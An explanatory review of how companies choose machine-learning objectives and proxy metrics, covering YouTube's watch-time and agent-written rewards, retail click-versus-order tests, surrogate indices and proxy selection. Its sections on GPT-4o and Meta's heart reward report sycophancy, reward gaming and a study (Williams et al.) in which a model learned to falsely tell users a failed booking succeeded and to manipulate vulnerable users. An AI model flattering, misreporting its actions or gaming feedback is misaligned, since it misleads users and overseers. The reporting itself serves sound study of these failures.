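### Faster tools and "performance bias"

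Trying a new target used to take days of preparing data and training models. Automated tools and AI coding assistants have made it much quicker, so a team can compare many more targets before it commits to one. It could then choose a target that fits the goal better, or one that merely gets a better score. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) ran an experiment to find out which happens, reported in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*.

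The participants were 48 science and technology students who had all taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. They had to choose a target for a model that would identify people whose mental health, or whose academic performance, had suffered from COVID-19. For each of these two tasks, they could use one of ten yes-or-no survey answers as the target or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets. Whenever they tried a target, the software immediately trained a model on it and reported the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it found.

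Each student did both tasks with two of four interfaces, so 24 students used each interface. Relevance here is a language model's estimate of how closely a target's wording matches the goal.

| Interface | Suggested targets | Relevance score shown | Final choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | No | More sensitive, less relevant |
| Performance first | Most sensitive at the top | No | More sensitive, less relevant |
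| Relevance first | Most relevant at the top | Yes | Less sensitive, more relevant |
| Pareto front | Best trade-offs between the two at the top | Yes | Less sensitive, more relevant |

Guo and colleagues use the term "performance bias" for the tendency to prefer a target that a model predicts well even when the target fits the goal poorly. The bias appeared even though the software made no suggestions. Students with the baseline interface began with relevant targets and gradually moved towards ones with higher sensitivity. Their final choices were 1.16 standard deviations less relevant than those made with the Pareto interface, a large difference for a change of interface. Students also took less time with the Pareto interface (286 seconds against 402), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

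The students did not seem to notice that they had drifted. Whichever interface they used, they rated their final choice "moderately relevant" and were equally satisfied and confident. This is a problem for interview studies, because a data scientist who had drifted in the same way would presumably tell an interviewer that the target fitted the goal.

Students who saw a relevance score may simply have learned to follow it, and the researchers then graded them on that same score. To check this, Guo and colleagues rebuilt the relevance ranking from the students' own comparisons of pairs of targets and found the same pattern. However, they selected the survey answers so that relevance and sensitivity would conflict, so the experiment cannot show how often the two conflict in a company. High sensitivity is also easy to achieve, because a model that flags everybody scores 100%. Professionals who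 know their field may be less influenced by a good score than students are.

The experiment also does not establish that speed causes the bias, because all four interfaces gave fast results and there was no slow one for comparison. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025) had reported a smaller version under the same title, with 20 participants. People who started from the machine's best-performing targets decided faster than people who started from their own ideas, and they too favoured targets that fitted the goal less well. But the two groups also differed in who proposed the targets, so speed may not have caused the bias there either.

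The bias resembles Kerr's argument about rewards, except that nobody here was paid for a higher score. Putting a number beside only one of the two qualities was enough to produce the bias. A company can easily add a number for the other quality, and even a rough one made a difference in this experiment.

### Who handles the requirements

Surveys reach more people than interviews but collect less detail about each project. The largest one here, *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024), received complete answers from 188 practitioners in 25 countries between January and April 2022. The survey asked who deals with a project's requirements, meaning what the system has to achieve and under what conditions, and respondents could name several roles. Project leads appeared in 56% of answers, data scientists in 55%, business analysts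 in 30%, and requirements engineers, who specialize in this work, in 11%.

The confidence intervals in the paper are about half a percentage point wide, which is far too narrow for a survey of this size. They seem to reflect the number of times the researchers resampled the answers rather than the number of respondents. An ordinary calculation gives a margin of error of at least plus or minus seven points, so project leads and data scientists are statistically tied. *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil* (2024) puts data scientists ahead, at 61% to 50% for project leaders, but only 70 people answered the question, and some of them may also be in the international survey.

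The survey results also call for caution because the respondents were mostly data scientists, followed by project leaders, and each group may be more aware of its own part in the work. Kalinowski and colleagues recruited them through partner companies and social media. Handling requirements is also a broader job than choosing a target, and it can begin after someone else has set the goal.

Even so, the answers fit what happened at CarCorp. When respondents described in their own words why projects fail, they most often mentioned difficulty in understanding the problem. About a third counted choosing metrics among the hardest parts of defining requirements, and 57% said the same of aligning requirements with the data. About 17% said their projects did not document requirements at all. Teams that did document them most often used a notebook, a file where data scientists keep code and results.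 A manager might have to read the code to find out why a model predicts one outcome and not another.

Respondents estimated that companies monitored fewer than 40% of their deployed models. If a target stopped reflecting the goal, many teams would have no routine way to find out.

### Goals set above the engineers

People who build recommender systems, the software that ranks products, posts or videos for each user, tend to talk about business metrics as given. For *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), Chen, Piao and colleagues interviewed six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects in 2021 at one Chinese platform for local services such as restaurants and travel. The company first tested a new model on past records, using AUC and a variant of it. If the model did well, the company tried it on real customers and used the click-through rate and purchase rate to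 decide whether to release it. The engineers explained how they raised these rates, but it is not clear from the published interviews who had chosen them as the measures.

They also knew what the rates did not measure. One engineer said that chasing accuracy would bring purchases in the short term but might eventually bore users enough that they left. The team had a hand-written rule for variety, such as at least three categories among the first ten items. They had no good metric for novelty, meaning something new that the user would like, and had left direct improvements for later. Chen and colleagues also interviewed 20 users. Almost all wanted more variety and novelty, and many complained that the system kept recommending the same sort of thing. This is close to what the multitask model predicts, although a sample from one platform cannot show that the missing metric caused the neglect.

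Engineers seem to have more freedom over secondary aims. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews held in 2022 with 11 technical staff at seven technology companies, each with over a billion customers a year. All 11 said their company had a team responsible for fairness, which typically first gave advice after a model had reached online testing. Most could decide whether to follow the advice. One would normally agree to drop a single input but wanted a wider discussion if the change meant a lot of work. Interviewees often had to favour one group of users over another, and one said there was no convincing standard procedure for doing so. The interviewees wrote their own fairness metrics, commonly more than five per project, and treated a system failure as more urgent than an unfair result.

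Studies from the business side are similarly vague about who chooses targets. *What-if Analysis for Business Professionals* (2022) found that companies divide broad goals such as revenue into smaller KPIs for each department. Two marketing managers, for instance, worked to improve the conversion rate, the share of prospective customers who become customers. One of the most specific descriptions of who chooses KPIs is in *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, which attributes the choice to "responsible organizational units".

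The gap exists partly because researchers can reach only some of the people involved. Passi and Barocas interviewed executives at DataVector, but their account of the car-loan project quotes nobody more senior than the director of data science. The bricolage study included a board member and a vice-president of data science, but they talked about building models, not about setting company goals. Yan and colleagues asked their interviewees not to disclose confidential information such as revenue or forthcoming products, and some interviewees did not want to be recorded. Few people would have taken part without these conditions, but they rule out much of what an outsider would need to know about why a company prefers one metric to another. Facebook executives at times overruled the teams that ranked the feed, and the evidence for this comes from internal documents and testimony, not from interviews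 about engineers' daily work.

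## What companies publish about the objectives they set

Companies sometimes explain publicly why they changed an objective, which researchers in the interview studies mostly could not find out. Their engineers publish papers about systems that worked, often with results from A/B tests on large numbers of users. Their blogs explain new policies and, occasionally, a failure. Both kinds of writer have an interest in how the company looks, so this material is better evidence of what a company tried and measured than of why its executives agreed to it.

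### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

When YouTube started building recommendations in 2008, it showed everyone the most popular videos. Later it personalised them and treated a click as a sign that the viewer would like a video. In a 2021 post on the history of the system, YouTube explained that clicks counted as successes even when the videos weren't what the viewer wanted. For example, someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on a promising title and find a fan in a bedroom talking about the match, then try the next video and find another fan doing the same.

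In March 2012 YouTube began to rank suggested videos by watch time, and it extended the change to search later that year. Views immediately fell by 20%. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the engineering executive Cristos Goodrow alternated between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. If the team had used views as its overall evaluation criterion (OEC), the change would have failed its A/B test.

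In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a 2012 post for people who make videos, YouTube gave three reasons for its focus. It argued that viewers who watched more were happier with what they had found. It also pointed out that households watched several hours of television a day, which left YouTube "a lot of growing to do", and that longer viewing could bring its partners more revenue. The 2021 post gives only the first reason.

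According to the 2012 post, the target was the length of the whole visit, including the videos watched after the suggested one. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a company cannot tell from the length of a visit whether people value a feed or merely fail to stop using it.

### Asking viewers whether the time was well spent

YouTube eventually made much the same objection itself. The 2021 post admits that its author had stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or a recipe. Fortune (2019) had already reported that critics inside and outside the company objected to the focus on watch time. YouTube used its corporate metrics to decide how to pay staff and how to build the recommendation system. It was planning a measure called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work. YouTube declined to discuss the new metrics with Fortune and did not say whether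 it had abandoned the old one.

By 2021 YouTube was measuring "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos that they rate four or five stars out of five in a survey. Most viewers never answer a survey, so a model predicts the rating they would have given. Suppose a viewer would watch a gossip video for 12 minutes, with a 40% chance of rating it highly, and a cookery lesson for 8 minutes, with a 75% chance. The lesson has more expected valued watchtime (8 × 0.75 = 6 minutes) than the gossip video (12 × 0.4 = 4.8 minutes), even though the viewer would watch it for less time.

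The predictions are based on answers from a small and possibly unusual group. On another video platform, fewer than 2% of questionnaires got a click, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026). YouTube keeps some survey answers out of training and compares the predictions with them. This is a good test of how well the model predicts the answers of people who respond to surveys, but it cannot show whether everyone else would have answered the same way.

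Some companies use the word "satisfaction" without surveying users. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) defines the reward for a short-video app as a weighted sum of play time, likes, shares and comments. The engineers set the weights by studying how each behaviour relates to the time users later spend in the app, so a reported gain in satisfaction may be a forecast of engagement. YouTube does survey viewers. In remarks to creators quoted by Search Engine Journal, Todd Beaupré of YouTube described the aim as finding out how viewers feel as well as what they do.

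Even a perfect survey would leave out people who never watch the video. YouTube's 2021 post gives the case of a viewer who is delighted by a film claiming that the Earth is flat. For such material YouTube overrides its own objective. Human evaluators rate videos for accuracy and potential harm, a model extends their ratings to the rest of the site, and the system demotes whatever it classes as borderline. (YouTube reports that demoting tabloid-style videos did not even cost it watch time.)

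### Learning the formula from later behaviour

Until about 2024, YouTube used a formula to combine its predictions of what each viewer would do. Engineers designed the formula, and an automated search tuned its settings. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes its replacement. The stated reason for the change was that the more settings such a formula has, the harder it becomes to add a signal or change the objective.

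The new system assumes that a viewer goes down a list of videos and at each one clicks, moves on or leaves. It ranks the videos by

score = P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

Lift is the satisfaction expected from a click and everything that follows it, minus the satisfaction expected if the viewer leaves the list. A video with a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance that the viewer leaves, and a lift of 4 scores 10/(10 + 10) × 4 = 2. A video with a 6% chance of a click, a 2% chance that the viewer leaves, and a lift of 3 scores 6/(6 + 2) × 3 = 2.25, so it ranks first even though viewers are less likely to click on it.

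The subtraction is there because someone who ignores the suggestions may come back through search or the home page and enjoy something there. When Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving to zero, the satisfaction credited to the page they were working on rose 0.2%, but the total for YouTube fell 0.46%. A team whose KPI was the satisfaction credited to its own page would have released that change.

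The first version of the system raised YouTube's main satisfaction metric by 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. Adding the model of how people go down a list raised it by a further 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%). A later version also took over setting the weights. Engineers now choose a minimum for each secondary objective, and the software adjusts the weights to keep each objective above its minimum. The same change to the model's design moved a secondary metric by 13.15% before this and by 1.46% afterwards.

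"Long-term" has a modest meaning here, since the system trains on what viewers did over the past few days and the A/B tests lasted about a week, too short to detect fatigue that builds slowly. Wu and colleagues do not define the satisfaction metric, but refer readers to an earlier Google paper for it.

### Agents that write the reward

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written by several of the same engineers, describes language-model agents that rewrite YouTube's ranking models, including the code that defines the reward. These agents are programs that use a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to carry out steps such as querying data, writing code and starting experiments. The engineers wanted help because there are on the order of a hundred signals and combinations to consider, and people could spend months trying the wrong ones.

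The work runs in two loops, and the fast one starts every five minutes. To find a better reward, an agent queries the logs for patterns, such as longer watch times for videos that people share, then edits the reward's code and trains a model on the result. The loop compares rewards using a proxy, such as how closely the model's scores match the videos that people watched for a long time. It cannot compare them by how accurately the resulting models predict them, because a reward based only on clicks is easier to predict than one based on clicks and satisfaction, so the cruder reward would win.

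The slow loop runs once a day. A second agent reads a journal of every past trial, picks the most promising candidates, trains them and tests them on some of YouTube's live users. It records the effect on the north star metrics and shuts down candidates that drop out of its top group. Its instructions list those metrics in order of importance and add guardrails, such as a 1% limit on how much a certain metric may rise.

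The agents produced two changes to the reward that improved the live metrics. One multiplied the existing reward by a new factor that reflects whether the viewer is actively engaging with content on the site. The other adjusted four settings of an existing reward. Engineers had tried for several months to find settings that helped both the page and YouTube as a whole, and the agents found them in two weeks using only live tests. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

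| Change to the reward | Effect on all of YouTube | Effect on the page |
|---|---|---|
| New factor | +0.05% (0.02% to 0.08%) | +0.17% (0.13% to 0.22%) |
| Four settings adjusted | +0.05% (0.01% to 0.08%) | +0.21% (0.13% to 0.29%) |

The meaning of these intervals depends on how many changes were tried. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while people run one to ten. If all 100 were live tests of changes that had no effect, two or three would still show a significant gain by luck. The effects on the page are too far from zero to be luck, but those on YouTube as a whole are less certain. Wang and colleagues report no correction for the number of changes tried.

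The agents' average improvement beat 64% of the changes that people had launched on that page in the previous six months when measured by the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% when measured by the page's own. That average includes changes to the models' structure and training as well as the two new rewards. By the published figures, it was about 0.03% for YouTube and 0.13% for the page, so the new rewards did better than the rest of the agents' work. But people may have launched some of their changes for other reasons, such as safety or cost, and those would be easy to beat on these metrics.

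Wang and colleagues say that engineers need only give the fast loop an initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. People still choose the north star metrics, their order, the guardrails and the proxies available to the fast loop, but software now writes the reward and its weights, which engineers and product managers used to write.

This makes the remaining human choices matter more. If the north star metrics omit something viewers care about, a search that tries ten or more times as many ideas is likely to be quicker to find a reward that exploits the omission. A reviewer who looks only at the metrics would see a success. Reading the reward code is a better check, and it is feasible because a typical change covers about ten lines. The goal also needs a more precise definition than the paper gives. The abstract describes rewards that target "long-term user engagement", while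 the formal problem statement refers to long-term satisfaction. Wang and colleagues expect engineers to spend more time on guardrails, ethical constraints and the system's long-term direction, but they do not describe how anyone would decide these.

### Training a shop on clicks or on orders

Shops have an easier problem than video sites, because a purchase follows within days and is close to what the business wants. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) covers 228 papers that each had at least one author from industry and an A/B test on a live service. Shops typically aimed to increase the total value of goods sold. News, video and music services tried to keep people on the platform longer and make money from that through subscriptions or advertising.

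Even so, many shops train their systems on clicks, which are plentiful. Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025), in *Clicks Versus Conversion*, tested this choice at their employer, the Swiss online retailer Digitec Galaxus. For the row of up to 16 similar items on a product's page, they trained one model to predict clicks, another to predict additions to the basket, and a third to predict orders. All three were the same kind of model, with the same inputs and three million examples from the same twelve weeks, so only the label differed.

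The test started on 30 April 2025 and ran for twelve days. A fourth group of customers saw the items sorted by how often people viewed them in the same visit, with no further model. Each group saw the row about 1.8 million times.

The model trained on clicks did not raise clicks, probably because the simple sorting already captured what people like to click on. The model trained on orders slightly reduced clicks but increased orders, and it raised the value of goods sold by more than five times as much as the click model did. In all the groups, a similar share of clicks led to a product that the customer had not seen in the past two weeks, so the order model did not get its results by showing people things they already knew.

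The "five times" figure is imprecise because the click model's effect on sales was not statistically significant, and a ratio with a denominator close to zero can change a great deal from one test to the next. It is safer to conclude that the order model led to significantly more sales than the click model. Weiss and colleagues say that earlier tests in other countries and product groups agreed with this one, but they do not claim that the result holds for other companies. The test also lasted only twelve days, too short to cover seasonal shopping.

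The equal training sets also removed the main practical advantage of clicks, their volume. Digitec Galaxus had found that extra click data no longer helped it, but a small shop may have too few orders to train on. The value of goods sold is also a proxy that leaves out returns, profit margins and whether customers regret what they bought.

For a shop with enough data, few fixes to an objective take less work than this one. The company could already measure orders, and changing the label took a few lines of code.

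### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a customer's order to optimize for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, behavior that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI published two explanations within days, the fuller one being *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

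In the last stage of training, OpenAI rewards a model's answers using several signals, and people choose the signals and their weights, as in a value model. The April update made several changes, including a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after an answer. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not publish a test with the new signal removed.

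The tests before launch mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it. The company launched the model despite the testers' doubts because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

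OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testers more say and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but not how it would measure that satisfaction.

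*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later described the commercial background, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Of the candidates for the update, one known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The version that replaced HH after the rollback was also sycophantic, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

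The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not measure the effect of the April reward, because HH was available for only a few days and cases found by reporters cannot show how often such crises occur.

Usage remained a target afterwards. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less readily. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Magzter describes a later memo in which Altman asked for "better use of user signals" to boost ChatGPT. Altman reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals, which had clearly raised daily use. The company missed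 another target, a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

The Journal's report also suggests that user approval was a larger part of GPT-4o's training than one added signal. In passages ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, people involved in the training say that OpenAI showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and trained the model on their preferences. Early versions that relied heavily on these preferences did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning.

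### Testing approval as a reward

OpenAI's account cannot separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the update's other changes. Meta ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of a feedback signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose it partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the team trained a model to predict which replies would get one and used its prediction as a reward.

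They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, keeping the weights on the helpfulness and safety rewards at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered about a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

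The "bye" column is a clear case of causal Goodhart. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes did so turn after turn to users who had not finished. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

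In absolute terms, the 28% gain is 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Han and colleagues give a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 37% for that gain and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Their formula treats every prompt as independent, but they assigned whole users to a version, and one user can send many prompts. The true intervals are therefore wider, and the smaller gain might not be distinguishable from zero. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness for the same version. They also don't report whether more people came back, which was a large part of the case for using hearts.

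Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) went further than a company could with real users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained a small open model from Meta on approval from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. The users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement.

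Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy-like conversations easy to influence. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while behaving normally with the rest. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests. Filtering the training data with a second model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers wrote both the users' weaknesses and the cues to them, so the study shows that a model can learn this behaviour from user approval, but does not estimate how often that would happen with real people.

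Approval may still get too much of the blame for sycophancy in general. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. Before any training on which answers people prefer, when the models had learned only from general text and example answers, they were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they would be afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data matters more than users' preferences.

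Their result doesn't rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause of sycophancy at OpenAI. The three models are small and learned from prepared sets of preferred and rejected answers, not from user ratings in a live product. But the result fits the wording of OpenAI's account, in which user feedback amplified a tendency the model already had. If that account is right, removing the signal would reduce sycophancy but not eliminate it.

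### Weights, failures and dissent

Meta's table of reward weights is unusual, as is X's release of its ranking weights. YouTube's papers report effects to a hundredth of a percent without identifying the metrics affected. In the 2026 paper, the north star metrics appear as "Metric#1" and "Metric#2", and the old reward as "(factorA+factorB)*exprC". A reader can tell that the new reward beat the old one, but not whether it favours anything a viewer would object to. Even Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their chart comparing predicted hearts with real ones. Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some of these details, since people who know a formula can tailor their content to it.

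Published accounts of failures are even rarer. Zou and Sun kept only papers whose methods had gone through a live test, and a company has little reason to write up a test that went badly. Their collection is therefore a good guide to what companies optimise, but not to how often they choose the wrong objective. Netflix provides a small exception. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a monitoring system that caught a sudden drop in one title's performance while similar titles held steady. The cause was an error in how the company assigned positive labels to that title. They do not say how long the error lasted or what it cost.

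Companies publish very little about internal disagreement. OpenAI went further than most by admitting that its testers had doubts, but it also wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the worry never reached the formal review. In that case, the people who knew most about the problem had no recognised way to stop the launch, which is a more serious fault than a missing test.

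## Company experiments that compare short-term metrics with long-term results

To find out whether short A/B tests lead it to choose the right changes, a company has to run some experiments for months and compare the late results with the early ones. Several companies have done this, and their results have become public through papers, blog posts, books and leaks.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues gathered much of this evidence in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (August 2026), after a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. They report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that some run over 100,000. A typical experiment lasts three days to three months.

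### Why teams rarely test on retention itself

Even a team that could wait a year would often learn little from retention, because most changes affect it too slightly to detect. Suppose a change raises retention by 0.1% and the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 0.2%. At the usual 5% significance level, a result is significant only if the estimate is at least 0.39% from zero, which would happen in about 8% of tests. The estimates in those tests would be at least about four times too large, and roughly one in eleven would have the wrong sign.

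If the same change moves a proxy by 1%, with the same standard error, 99.9% of tests will be significant. The team would need about 31 times as many users to detect the effect on retention 80% of the time, and other teams want those users for their own experiments.

### The surrogate index

Medical researchers have the same problem. They may need decades to learn whether a cancer drug prolongs life, so they use tumour size as a surrogate, an early outcome that stands in for a later one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out how to combine several surrogates into one forecast. The surrogate index is the long-term outcome one would expect for a person, given their short-term outcomes and what was known about them beforehand:

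index = E[long-term outcome | short-term outcomes, background]

An analyst uses old records that contain both short-term metrics and long-term results to build an index that predicts the second from the first, then calculates it for everyone in a new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the group with the change minus the average in the group without it.

For the news app, old records might show that one-year retention is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra article read per week and 2 points higher for each extra day the app is opened. If a redesign adds 0.4 articles and 0.1 days, the forecast gain in retention is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 points.

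The forecast is right on average under three assumptions:

- Chance decides who gets the change, or the analyst can adjust for whatever else does. An A/B test takes care of this.
- Short-term and long-term outcomes have the same relationship in the old records as in the experiment. This could fail if a rival app has launched in the meantime.
- The change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes in the index. This is the surrogacy assumption.

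Nobody can check surrogacy with these two datasets alone, because the old records do not show who got the change and the experiment has not reached the twelfth month. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, where they had nine years of results. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and forecast them using records from three other sites. Six quarters of data were enough to produce an estimate close to the real effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct measurement's.

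Unlike a training course, which ends, a new ranking formula stays in place. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change like this keeps affecting users after the test, so it violates the usual form of the surrogacy assumption.

A forecast based on a surrogate can predict a benefit when the treatment does harm. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with a better outcome, but makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. People with fewer irregular heartbeats were less likely to die of heart disease, and regulators approved the drug, but later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths.

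One cause is a side effect that changes the long-term result but not the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a toxic drug whose danger grows with its benefit. In the news app, the redesign might get its extra visits by sending misleading alerts. If the alerts drive away 0.6% of all subscribers, the true effect on retention is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, even though the index still forecasts a gain.

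### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Old user records can also mislead because people with a lot of free time read more articles and stay subscribed longer. Reading can then appear to cause retention when free time explains both. Pandora, a music-streaming service, ran a 21-month experiment on the number of advertisements. According to Sigerson and colleagues, methods that relied on ordinary user records often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its sign wrong.

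Large companies can instead search their past experiments for short-term metrics that moved with the north star metric. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system at Google. They measured each metric's sensitivity, meaning how often it moved significantly, and its alignment, meaning how closely its short-term effect tracked the long-term effect on the north star. More sensitive metrics tended to be less aligned. The short-term value of the north star itself, daily active users, was the most aligned and the least sensitive.

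They then looked for weighted averages of metrics that did well on both counts, and tested one as a proxy in more than 500 later experiments. The proxy moved significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star moved significantly, the proxy detected this 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction in these experiments, and the team had seen this in under 1% of experiments elsewhere. But the experiments used to build the proxy ran for only 30 days, and "long-term" meant the last seven days, so a change that wears users out over three months would go undetected.

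Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, put both qualities into one formula:

quality = alignment / √(1 + noise / spread)

Here alignment is the correlation between a change's true effects on the proxy and on the north star. Noise is the variance that chance adds to the proxy's measured effect in one experiment, and spread is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments. Noise shrinks as an experiment gets more users, so the best proxy depends on the experiment's size. In this invented example, B is better in the small test and A in the large one:

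| Proxy | Alignment | Noise / spread in a small test | Quality in the small test | Quality with eight times the users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The paper's best real proxy, built from 307 past tests, had a quality of 0.30. Under the paper's assumptions, the proxy's measured effect and the true effect on the north star have the same sign in about 60% of experiments, compared with 50% by chance. That figure includes many experiments with tiny effects, and agreement should be better when the proxy changes a lot. The result is still modest, given how many past tests were available to build the proxy.

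Chance can also make a proxy look better than it is. If the group that gets the change happens to contain more enthusiastic users, the proxy and the north star both rise. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that errors in many of their metrics were correlated with errors in the north star at about 0.6, so their method subtracts this shared noise. Zito and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure can't easily separate this noise from real alignment.

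Larger experiments do not correct for a poor proxy. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) simulated changes that had no effect on the north star and launched any that significantly raised the proxy. Larger experiments let more of these useless changes through because they reliably detect a real rise in the proxy even when the north star does not improve. Chou proposes blending the two metrics and giving the north star more weight as experiments grow. In 15 Netflix tests, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star, the best blend gave clicks 52% of the weight at 5 million members per group and about 10% at 25 million.

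Netflix already uses past tests in this way. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments (2025)* reports that the company used 123 past tests to justify replacing an older proxy and had since computed the new one for 257 tests.

All these methods assume that new experiments will resemble past ones, which may stop being true once a team knows what its proxy is. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, a post for Spotify's experimentation product, Schultzberg recalls teams that raised a proxy by 20% while the north star metric barely moved. Better recommendations should produce more likes, because a listener who likes a song probably means to come back to it. But a larger like button also produces more likes without improving the recommendations. Schultzberg gives no data, though Goodhart's law would predict this effect. Participants at the 2026 workshop described a similar case, in which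 a team could lift engagement at seven days by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

### Experiments that changed direction

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave people worse results, and queries and revenue went up. People who did not find what they wanted searched again, and some clicked on advertisements instead. Total queries equal visits multiplied by queries per visit. Bad results raise queries per visit immediately but reduce visits slowly. If queries per visit jumped by 10% and visits then fell by 1% a week, total queries would stay above their old level for nine weeks.

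Bing also deliberately made its results less relevant to see how users would respond. Sigerson and colleagues report that people worked harder at rephrasing their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Users also take time to respond to changes in advertising. Google ran long experiments on Search to measure "ad blindness", in which users learn to ignore advertisements, and its opposite, "ad sightedness". The effects of showing more or fewer advertisements rose steeply at first and then levelled off, though on mobile phones they were still growing after many weeks. At Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. A short test of extra advertisements would therefore include the new revenue from the first day but only part of the eventual loss of attention.

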